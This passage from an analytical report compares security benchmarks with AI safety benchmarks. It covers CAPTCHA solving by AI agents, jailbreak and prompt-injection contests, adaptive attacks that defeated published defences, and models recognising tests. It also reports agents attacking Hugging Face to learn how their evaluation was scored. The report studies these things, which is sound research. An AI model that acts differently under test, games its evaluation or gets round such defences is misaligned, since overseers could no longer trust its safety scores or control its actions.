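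Asirra also kept working for some websites long after Golle's attack. In a discussion on RoboWiki's *Update problems* (2013), the owner of a small wiki said that Asirra had completely stopped spam registrations, which had been arriving about once a day. Presumably nobody had thought a small wiki worth attacking with a cat-and-dog classifier.

Researchers did solve the AI problem, in line with the founding argument, but Asirra did little to bring that about. Sermanet had already won part of the ImageNet contest with software that also turned out to be good at telling cats from dogs. The advance came from work on general image recognition and broke the CAPTCHA as a side effect.

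### Google's image test

Google's reCAPTCHA, the market leader, asked visitors to pick out the pictures that contained a given object, such as traffic lights. In 2016 researchers built a system that solved 70.78% of its image challenges, taking about 19 seconds each. Another system later solved 83.25% in about the same time. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, 2024) describes an attack that could solve 100%. Attacks clearly improved, although the three scores aren't directly comparable because Google kept changing the test and its defences.

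Meanwhile, people had become worse than bots at solving CAPTCHAs. In 2023 Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use, and compared their accuracy with published figures for bots. The people were right 50% to 85% of the time, depending on the puzzle, and the bots 85% to 100%. The comparison is rough because the bots were tested in separate experiments under different conditions. Even so, a test that admits bots more often than people fails the first half of the 2003 definition, and making the puzzles harder would probably lock out more people.

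### What a pass costs

An attacker doesn't need a program at all, because people will solve CAPTCHAs for money. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fix Wikimedia captchas*, a page from the issue tracker of the foundation behind Wikipedia, puts the price at around $0.001 each. If a bot's attempts cost c and succeed with probability s, it pays c / s per pass on average. The attacker can choose whichever is cheaper:

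price of a pass = the smaller of c / s and $0.001.

Attackers can pay people about $1 to solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs, so even a CAPTCHA that no program could solve would let them open 1,000 accounts for about that price. A bot that succeeds only 10% of the time is already cheaper than people if each attempt costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Raising its success rate to 100% makes each pass ten times cheaper, but an attacker still saves at most a tenth of a cent per account compared with paying people. Researchers reported solving rates for two decades, but these rates are little help in judging security without the cost of each bot attempt and the price of human solving.

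Paid solving is also missing from the original argument for CAPTCHAs. The test can work as designed, admitting only people, while spammers pay some of those people to solve it.

Wikimedia's CAPTCHA, a distorted English phrase, shows how much protection a broken puzzle can still provide. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a developer found in 2014 that it had "essentially no resistance" to free text-recognition software. The developer wrote changes that defeated the software, but Wikimedia didn't deploy them.

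Wikimedia staff nevertheless estimate that the CAPTCHA keeps out between 66% and 99% of spambots. The range is wide because Wikimedia could barely measure the effect. When staff switched the CAPTCHA off as an experiment, a lot of spam arrived immediately. Most spambots are very crude, which fits the wider evidence that real attackers prefer simple tactics.

The puzzle still misses roughly 2,000 to 10,000 spambots a month, which volunteers have to block by hand, and an estimated 20–30% of human attempts fail. It also shuts out people who can't see the image and is harder for those who don't read English.

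Defenders of CAPTCHAs reply that the puzzles only have to raise an attacker's costs. The Wikimedia page argues that if passing costs more and spam earns less, spamming eventually stops being profitable. hCaptcha, which sells CAPTCHAs, says it regularly saw total attack volume fall by 70–90% in 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of the remaining attacks succeeded. The argument is convincing for bulk spam, where each account earns almost nothing, but an attacker who expects to make $5 from an account won't be put off by a CAPTCHA that costs a tenth of a cent to pass.

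### From puzzles to browsing history

CAPTCHA providers stopped relying on the answer alone. By 2016 reCAPTCHA assessed the risk of each request before choosing how hard a puzzle to show, if any. Plesner found evidence that the version tested in 2024 relied heavily on cookies and browser history to decide whether a visitor was human. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate and evaluate hCaptcha to replace Wikimedia's Fancy Captcha*, a developer explains that a correct solution isn't enough for hCaptcha to rule out a bot. The service also looks at how many requests and solutions come from the same source, and the developer thought it would hardly be worth using without visitors' IP addresses.

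Wikimedia later planned a trial of hCaptcha for 2025–26 in a mode described on Wikimedia Phabricator as "99.9% passive", apparently meaning that almost no visitor would see a puzzle.

A public contest can't easily score this kind of defence, because its organisers can release three million photographs of pets but not the browsing histories of the people who sorted them. Performance also depends on the website. Leonard tested a university site in July 2026 and found that reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing a puzzle, was ineffective on sites with little traffic. It consistently gave an automated browser more than 0.9 out of 1. Passive checks reduce privacy too, and some Wikimedia contributors objected to sending readers' data to an outside company.

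### General AI agents

The programs that beat Asirra and reCAPTCHA each did only one task. Since 2025 researchers have also tested general AI agents, which view a screen and operate a web browser for their users. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) covered 20 types of modern puzzle and left out distorted text and simple image sorting as too easy. People passed 93.3% of the time, and every agent did far worse, including the best one, OpenAI's o3. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026) used puzzles designed around things that people still do better than agents. It reported pass rates of 98.8% for people and 5.9% for the best agent.

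Agents had largely caught up on more familiar puzzles. In June, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, including text, sliders and jigsaws, and four of the models solved every text puzzle. In October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used existing agent software and its own system to run newer models on nine types from the same benchmark, this time also checking whether the agent's behaviour looked acceptable.

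| Model | June, answer only | October, with behaviour checks, existing software | October, with behaviour checks, researchers' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 11.1% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 42.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 61.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 66.7% | 80.0% |

The behaviour checks probably explain much of the drop from the first column to the second, though the software and the mix of puzzles also changed. On 13 of 90 tasks, GPT-5.5 with the existing software answered correctly but failed the behaviour check. Neither test reproduced all the information a live service has about a visitor, such as the history of an IP address.

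Ordinary visual puzzles are therefore nearly obsolete as a barrier to software. The best agents solve most familiar types, and behaviour checks slow them without stopping them. Newly designed puzzles were still effective in early 2026, but that result may already be out of date, because the success rate with the same existing software rose from 11.1% with GPT-5.4 to 66.7% with GPT-5.5.

For bulk abuse, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs is still cheaper than using a model. GPT-5.5 used about 23,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task with the existing software. If a million tokens cost $1, each successful pass would cost about 3.6 cents, or 36 times what Wikimedia's page gives for a human solver. But a few cents hardly matter when an agent is already booking a hotel for its owner. The website may even want that customer, but a test that only separates people from programs can't distinguish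 a customer's agent from an abusive program.

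## Why scores fell between the test and use: the series compared

Progress in the Asirra contest carried over because its photographs came from the live service. In most of the other series, error rates rose sharply once researchers moved from the contest's data to recordings, videos or files from elsewhere. Such a rise can have several causes, which need different remedies. A bank can fix a fake-voice detector that is only badly calibrated by choosing a new threshold, but a detector that has learned to rely on silence needs new training data.

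### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Observation that would identify it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the leaderboard | Scores fall on new cases from the same source, most of all for heavily tuned entries | Possibly the 2010 NIST test, where the best published error fell below 1% |
| Shortcut | A trivial model that uses only the accidental feature scores well, and full models fail without that feature | Silence before speech in ASVspoof 2019 |
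| Different source | Scores fall on another collection from the same period, and recover after training on part of it | Windows malware from SOREL-20M |
| Drift | Errors grow with the age of the training data, and retraining on recent cases reduces them | Android malware |
| Adaptive attackers | Errors rise on attacks that someone altered after studying the detector, but not on unaltered ones | The 2019 malware evasion contest |
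| Different operating point or base rate | The system still separates the cases well, but its threshold is wrong or most of its alarms are false | The ASVspoof 5 winners |
| Wrong labels | Rechecking disputed cases changes the score, although the system's answers stay the same | Spam labelled by a mail provider's customers |
| Testing one component | The component does worse once earlier checks have removed the easy cases | Malware detection by behaviour |

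Scores usually fall for several reasons at once. The malware detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested caught about 95% of malware in a sandbox and 17% on customers' computers, a loss of 78 percentage points. The sandbox score fell by about 35 points when the researchers used the harder mix of programs that a behaviour detector has to judge in use. Training on recordings from customers' computers recovered about 32 points, which leaves about 11 unexplained. This division is rough because each share depends on the order of the changes.

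### How much comes from tuning to the leaderboard

An entrant can raise a leaderboard score without learning anything about the problem. Suppose a contest has 100 yes-or-no questions and reports the score of every entry. The entrant submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses each set that scores below 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined entry will score about 79% on the contest's questions but 50% on new ones. With 10,000 questions, the same trick would score only about 53%. *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, proposes a leaderboard designed to resist this trick, and notes that Kaggle users had often complained that public scores were higher than final ones.

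Kaggle's records are a good way to measure overfitting to a test set. The website splits each test set, normally at random, into a public part, whose scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Because the split is random, a large and consistent gap between the two scores suggests tuning to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

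Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two percentage points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Even among the top 10% of entries in the four busiest contests, the gap was about one point. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one had not split its test data at random, and the other four had very little test data, such as a public part of 90 examples or recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

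Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined two image collections that researchers had tuned their models on for almost a decade. They built a new test set for each, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the loss into three parts:

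new error − old error = effect of tuning + effect of different data + chance.

With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance could explain only about one point. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared many models. If tuning were to blame, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, accuracy on the new ImageNet set followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

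A model that scored 70% on the old pictures would therefore score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% about 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 11 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracy almost exactly by choosing only the easiest pictures they had collected.

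Other work confirms that overfitting happens, without showing that it is common or large. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics contest on Kaggle with almost 2,000 participants. The leader on the public leaderboard had adjusted settings semi-automatically to improve the public score, and finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) argues that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, but its examples are the contests with the largest gaps, which are not typical. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search engine leaderboard, the top public entry ranked about third or fourth on 45 private queries. That is too few queries to tell whether it lost the lead because of tuning or chance.

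A small hidden test that organisers reuse for years is a greater worry. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. That is about 100 scores for each task, whereas the busiest accuracy contest in the Kaggle study had about seven public test cases for each submission. The ARC organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

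Many security tests also have fewer independent examples than their size suggests. A speaker verification test can have millions of trials but only a few hundred speakers, and the 2019 ASVspoof test had thousands of fakes from 13 programs. The Kaggle contest with data from seven people had a large gap despite its roughly 4,000 test examples. The reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet may therefore not apply fully to security.

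Overfitting to the public leaderboard can't explain the largest losses. The winner of the Deepfake Detection Challenge did far worse on the sealed internet videos than on the sealed contest videos, even though entrants had seen neither set.

The losses in security also have different causes from those in image recognition. Müller and colleagues, who split the losses of fake-voice detectors into "hardness" and "difference", cite a similar experiment with CIFAR-10. Image models lost about 15 points on a newer test set, 10 from hardness and five from difference. For fake voices found online, difference explained nearly all of the loss. This probably helps explain why rankings carried over so much better in image recognition. A harder test lowers every model's score by a similar amount, while different data lower each detector's score according to how much it relied on clues that the new data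 lack.

### Faults in published research

The problem lies partly in the shared data sets and partly in how researchers choose to use them. Arp and colleagues checked 30 security papers for ten common faults. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements.

Arp and colleagues found at least three of the faults in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the problem properly. In 73%, the researchers used information that a working system would not have, such as files that did not exist yet. More than half of the papers used unsuitable performance measures, and more than half did not adequately consider attacks on the detector. The papers discussed only 22% of these faults. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors, and the 49 who replied agreed, on average, with 63% of the findings about specific faults.

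These counts don't show how much the faults raised the scores, so Arp and colleagues also repeated some experiments. One tested software that identifies programmers by their coding style, using entries to a programming contest. Many entrants had pasted their own template into every entry, including code they never used. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. After the methods were retrained on cleaned files, their accuracy was only 6% and 7% lower than in the original test. They could learn real differences in style, but had relied on the template when it was there.

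In another experiment, a neural-network system called KITSUNE used 115 features of network traffic to look for an attack on household devices. It detected 88.2% of the malicious traffic at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A simple rule based only on packet counts detected 99.6%. The staged attack changed traffic volume so much that the test could not show whether the more complex system was worth having.

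Kanchi and colleagues reviewed 35 security papers, 32 of which reported that a problem with the data had hurt performance. Twenty mentioned limited or biased training data, 14 mentioned drift and six mentioned files altered to fool the detector. The last figure may be low only because few researchers tested for such attacks, as the audit by Arp and colleagues suggests.

### KDD Cup 1999

Researchers can keep using a test for many years after others have published its faults. In 1998 DARPA sponsored a simulation of network traffic at a US Air Force base to test intrusion detection software. Engineers generated the normal traffic artificially and inserted attacks by hand, because nobody can know the intention behind every connection on a real network. The next year the KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used a version of this data that reduced each connection to 41 features.

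*KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (Brugger, 2007) recounts the early criticism. John McHugh pointed out that nobody had checked whether the simulated traffic resembled real traffic. In 2003 Mahoney and Chan found a shortcut in a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, which was 126 or 253 in the attack packets but 127 or 254 in nearly all the normal ones. Brugger reports that several security researchers said they would reject any paper based only on the DARPA data, and urged everyone to stop using the KDD Cup version too.

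In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues disagreed that the packet-counter shortcut could affect the KDD Cup data, because the 41 features don't include the counter. But they found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They also trained seven standard methods three times each, and all 21 models correctly classified more than 86% of the test records, so the scores could hardly separate a good detector from an ordinary one.

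The mix of traffic was also unrealistic. About 80% of the training records were attacks, but *A review of KDD99 dataset usage in intrusion detection and machine learning* (Özgür and Erdem, 2016) estimates that about 99.99% of the traffic on a typical network is normal. Tavallaee and colleagues mention published methods with a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 80% of connections were attacks, 99.7% of such a detector's alarms would be correct, compared with only about 1% if one connection in 10,000 were an attack.

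Researchers kept using the data despite these problems. Özgür and Erdem counted 14 journal articles that used it in 2010 and 46 in 2015. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) cites a survey of 39 studies from 2017–2020, 66% of which used the KDD Cup data or NSL-KDD, Tavallaee and colleagues' cleaned version. NSL-KDD has no duplicates and includes more of the difficult records, but its traffic is still simulated.

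Researchers had few alternatives, and the data were free, came with ready-made features and allowed comparison with hundreds of earlier papers. The criticism also didn't reach everyone. Brugger observed that the data had lost their reputation among network security researchers but were still popular in data mining, where reviewers may not have known about the faults.

Newer data sets also have faults. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), data sets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity have largely replaced the DARPA data, but users found that the newer sets contain duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that such errors in the institute's 2017 data set substantially change reported performance. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*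 (2026) cites an analysis of seven popular data sets that linked six recurring faults to poor performance on operating networks.

Companies rarely deployed the kind of detector that this research produced, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) argued that the task was badly suited to machine learning. Learning methods are good at recognising things similar to their training examples, but these detectors were supposed to find attacks unlike any seen before. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual events are common and mostly harmless. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and analysts can't tell what happened or what to do about it from an alarm that only flags something unusual. Realistic test data were also very hard to obtain.

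A better data set would have solved only the last of these problems. Spam filters had an easier task in nearly every respect, since they learned from many examples of both spam and good mail, and users could quickly see when a filter had made a mistake.

### The series side by side

| Series | Carry-over shown | Causes of failure or uncertainty | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST speaker evaluations | Adoption of methods; large gains also appeared on forensic calls | Different recordings and costs; no deliberate imitation | Good for methods, almost none for banks' error rates |
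| VoxCeleb | Adoption of data and models; little rank carry-over to phone speech | Different source | Moderate: several retests, none on live calls |
| ASVspoof | Little score or rank carry-over; some gains from large speech models | Different source, shortcuts, badly set thresholds | Strong for free detectors, thin for commercial ones |
| LivDet | None shown | New materials and ways of making fakes | Weak: contest results only |
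| Deepfake Detection Challenge | Little score carry-over; no reliable ranking of the leaders | Different source, poor calibration, rarity of fakes | Strong for internet videos, weak for adoption |
| TREC Spam Track | Rank carry-over to private mail; success in a live contest; some adoption | Wrong labels, slow feedback, users who want different mail | Strong for single mailboxes, weak for large providers |
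| EMBER and other malware collections | Probable adoption of tree-based models; little score carry-over | Different source, drift, shortcuts, testing one component | Strong across collections; one study of customers' computers |
| Malware evasion contest | Some attack carry-over to commercial file scanners | Entrants had copies of the detectors | Weak: one team's test |
| Asirra contest | Probable attack carry-over | No attack on the live service | Good: the photographs came from the service |
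| KDD Cup 1999 | None shown | Simulated traffic, duplicates, unrealistic base rate | Strong for the faults, indirect for products |

Scores carried over best where systems could learn from data in the setting where they were used. The spam filters at TREC started with no training and learned from each mailbox as they went. The contest therefore ranked them on how well they learned, and that ranking held up on private mail even though the public mail was partly artificial. Fake-voice contests mostly ranked detectors that had finished learning, and those detectors did badly on new kinds of recording.

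The Android malware results fit this explanation. When researchers retrained five detectors on each of two collections, the same three ranked highest on both, although every score changed. Speaker verification is a partial exception. The newest method in the forensic test did worse than an older one, even though both were trained on telephone-quality speech.

Large improvements also carried over more reliably than small ones. The advantage of x-vectors over the oldest speaker verification method was large enough to survive a considerable change in the data. The leading entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge were so close together that changing the videos nearly reversed their order. A buyer can reasonably use a leaderboard to rule out weak methods, but needs a local test to choose among the best.

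Successful attacks seem to carry over more easily than successful defences, because an attacker needs only one working method, while a defender has to stop them all, including ones invented after the contest. The Asirra winner could use the same classifier on any photograph from the service. A fingerprint detector that stopped nearly every fake in 2019 could still fail against fakes made with a different glue.

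These patterns rest on ten series, too few for a statistical test, and the favourable features tend to occur together. TREC had real spam, carefully checked labels, immediate feedback and attackers who were not responding to the entrants' filters, so one cannot tell from that contest alone which feature mattered most. Later spam experiments changed one condition at a time and showed that delayed feedback and wrong labels each made filters worse.

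Missing data from operators could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers have good reason to publish surprising failures, so detectors that work well may get less attention. But companies are more likely to publish good results than bad ones.

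## How far AI safety benchmarks share these weaknesses

Safety benchmarks are standard tests of whether a model behaves safely or resists misuse, and AI developers use them when deciding whether to release a model. Most now test large language models and the agents built on them. The benchmarks cover four things, some of which resemble the security contests much more than others.

| What the benchmark tests | Typical test | Typical score | Closest security series |
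|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Written requests that the model should decline | Share of requests refused | Spam filtering |
| Resistance to manipulated inputs | Attempts to override the model's rules or its user's instructions | Share of attacks that succeed | Malware evasion contests |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tasks such as breaking into a practice computer | Share of tasks completed | CAPTCHA-solving contests |
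| Honesty and other tendencies | Questions or staged situations in which the model could mislead or misbehave | Share of bad answers or choices | None |

A model that refuses some requests and answers others does much the same job as a spam filter. Answering a harmful request is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called AIR 2024, which takes its categories of harm from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A second language model grades each response, and the main result is the share of requests refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

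Base rates also affect what a safety benchmark score implies for deployment. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and its model answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the model answers 200 harmful requests a day. If one in 100,000 is harmful, it answers two. In both cases, it refuses about 100,000 harmless requests a day. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark scores with estimates of how common harmful requests are, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

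Tests of manipulated inputs are the most similar to the security contests, since they also have an attacker, a defence and an error rate. These inputs include jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. In a dangerous-capability test, the model plays the attacker, so a high score is a warning. The security contests offer the least guidance on tests of honesty and other tendencies, which have no outside attacker and often no agreed right answer.

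### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, including tests of bias and toxic language, and counted how many had certain features.

| Feature | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges rather than conversations | 143 | 68% |
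| Base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

A pass-or-fail rate counts a mildly rude answer and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity include a principled reason for their levels. Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but mostly in disclaimers.

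These counts show how common the designs are, but not how far the scores mislead. The TREC Spam Track also used fixed data, yet its rankings carried over to private mail. A single exchange may be enough to test whether a model repeats a slur. Experiments that give the same system an easier and a harder version of a task provide stronger evidence.

### Exercises and real code

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) includes such a comparison in its test of whether AI agents can do security research. Each agent received the paper and code for a defence meant to protect an image classifier from deliberately altered pictures, and had to write a program that altered pictures slightly so that the protected classifier got them wrong. The benchmark contained 51 defences in real research code and 24 from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

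An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the defences in research code. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences. Anyone who used the exercises to decide which agent was more dangerous would have picked the wrong one, though the evidence for this reversal is weak because the agents differed by only about four of the 51 research defences.

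Current models are far more capable than those of early 2025, so the success rates are out of date. The measured gap may have understated the real one, because Carlini and colleagues could include only code they managed to run, and most of the code they tried didn't run.

Many tests of hacking ability also use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, and concluded that these challenges tend to overestimate real-world ability. Memorised answers are one reason. According to the survey, researchers working on CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark, detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% once they removed these cases.

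### Old attacks and new ones

Researchers often test a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injections on a published list of attacks that worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Some of the defences gave the model extra instructions or training. Others filtered its inputs and outputs, or relied on a check that attackers weren't supposed to know about. The researchers' attack programs repeatedly tried many attacks, scored the results and used the most successful attacks to produce the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

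The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can distinguish it from its user's instructions, had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. People and an automated search both attacked one set of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

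These are worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues gave the attack programs a lot of computing power and, when attacking filters, the filter's own confidence scores. They didn't try to measure how much effort an attacker would need to break each defence, and a real service could suspend an account after hundreds of failed attempts. They also tested different defences in different ways, so their results can't be used to rank the 12 defences. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of how a defence will perform against a determined attacker.

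Scoring can also fail, because many benchmarks use a language model or another classifier to decide whether an attack succeeded, and an attack can fool this grader as well as the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Public contests on AI agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run some of the largest contests of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored. Nearly 2,000 people tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

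The success rate depends heavily on what one counts. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but so did 12.7% of user sessions, which could include several attempts. Every model also failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour, a success rate of 100%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

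If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.4% chance of success per attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. They aren't independent, but the organisers found a similar pattern when they turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. Most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private and update the attacks through later contests.

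*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest that covered only prompt injections. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 and about a 59% chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

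Participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. They gave each AI company in the project the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to government AI institutes in the UK and the US. Sharing the attacks should help the companies fix weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that they fixed them.

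Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest came closer to testing a whole product, in this case a simulated email assistant. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences missed it, and the assistant then sent a message with the right contents to the right address (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of attempts met all these conditions.

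The organisers then strengthened the defences. In the second phase, nobody got past the full set protecting GPT-4o-mini, the harder of the two models to attack. The organisers had changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most.

The attacks had also become harder to detect. One text filter recognised 60.4% of the attacks that triggered the assistant in the first phase, but only 42.5% of those in the second. A language model acting as a judge did much better, at 99.4% and 96.5%. Neither wrongly flagged any of the organisers' 300 harmless emails, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be too high for an assistant that reads hundreds of emails a day.

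Results on older benchmarks did little to predict how models would handle these attacks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest, 32% succeeded against Meta SecAlign, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks, and 22.8% succeeded against GPT-5, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier tests of agents. Part of this difference may come from the choice of attacks, since attacks that have already worked on some model are harder to resist than a random sample.

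The weakness also exists in real products. In 2025 Microsoft issued a security notice about an email-based prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. It is less clear how much the contest improved the products. Microsoft (2025) says it uses Spotlighting and a filter called Prompt Shields, both of which contestants attacked, and Microsoft has also offered Spotlighting to developers as a product feature. But it had developed both defences before the contest. It describes the contest as part of the groundwork for its next defences and names no product change that resulted from it.

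Spotlighting is also one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Microsoft says the company doesn't depend on stopping every injection. The company also limits what data an assistant can reach, blocks known ways of sending data out, and asks users to approve some actions. As with antivirus products, the error rate of one defence doesn't tell us the error rate of the whole system.

### Models that recognise a test

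A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a fake-voice detector gives a recording the same score in a contest as in a bank. The model could behave better than usual, or worse if it treats a staged situation as having no real consequences. The closest precedent is malware that stops before doing anything harmful when it detects a sandbox. Antivirus researchers expect malware to hide, but the organisers of the security contests had no reason to suspect this of the systems they were scoring.

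*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model got up to five yes-or-no questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing would score 0.5. TREC used the area above the curve, which is one minus this figure. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the same company's older ones.

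Accidental clues may explain part of this. Agents' work made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the test transcripts, so a rule that labelled every chat a test would score about 0.60. The writing style of the model in the transcript also affected the answers. But such clues are unlikely to explain scores near 0.9, and a model could also use them during a real test.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked. Their results don't show whether a model considers the possibility of a test unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it.

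The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in staged situations. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that saying they are being tested has little effect on how models behave.

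The two findings can both be right, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined had different internal representations for prompts from tests and prompts from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

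This research doesn't show how much a typical safety score would change if models couldn't recognise tests. Until someone measures that, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weaker evidence about deployment than a spam filter's low test error rate.

An agent can also interfere with the test itself. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. Entrants in the older contests could tune their systems to the scoring, but the systems themselves, such as the spam filters at TREC, could not search for the answers.

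### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that a general model isn't a single-purpose detector. Everyone can agree in principle on whether a voice is fake, but whether an answer is harmful often depends on who is asking and why. Yu and colleagues point out that the same ability lets a model teach chemistry and help someone cause harm. A more capable model can therefore do better on ordinary tests but be less safe. These differences are a good reason not to read a refusal rate like an EER, but they also give buyers less reason to trust a safety score, because a model with thousands of uses can meet more situations that the test left out.

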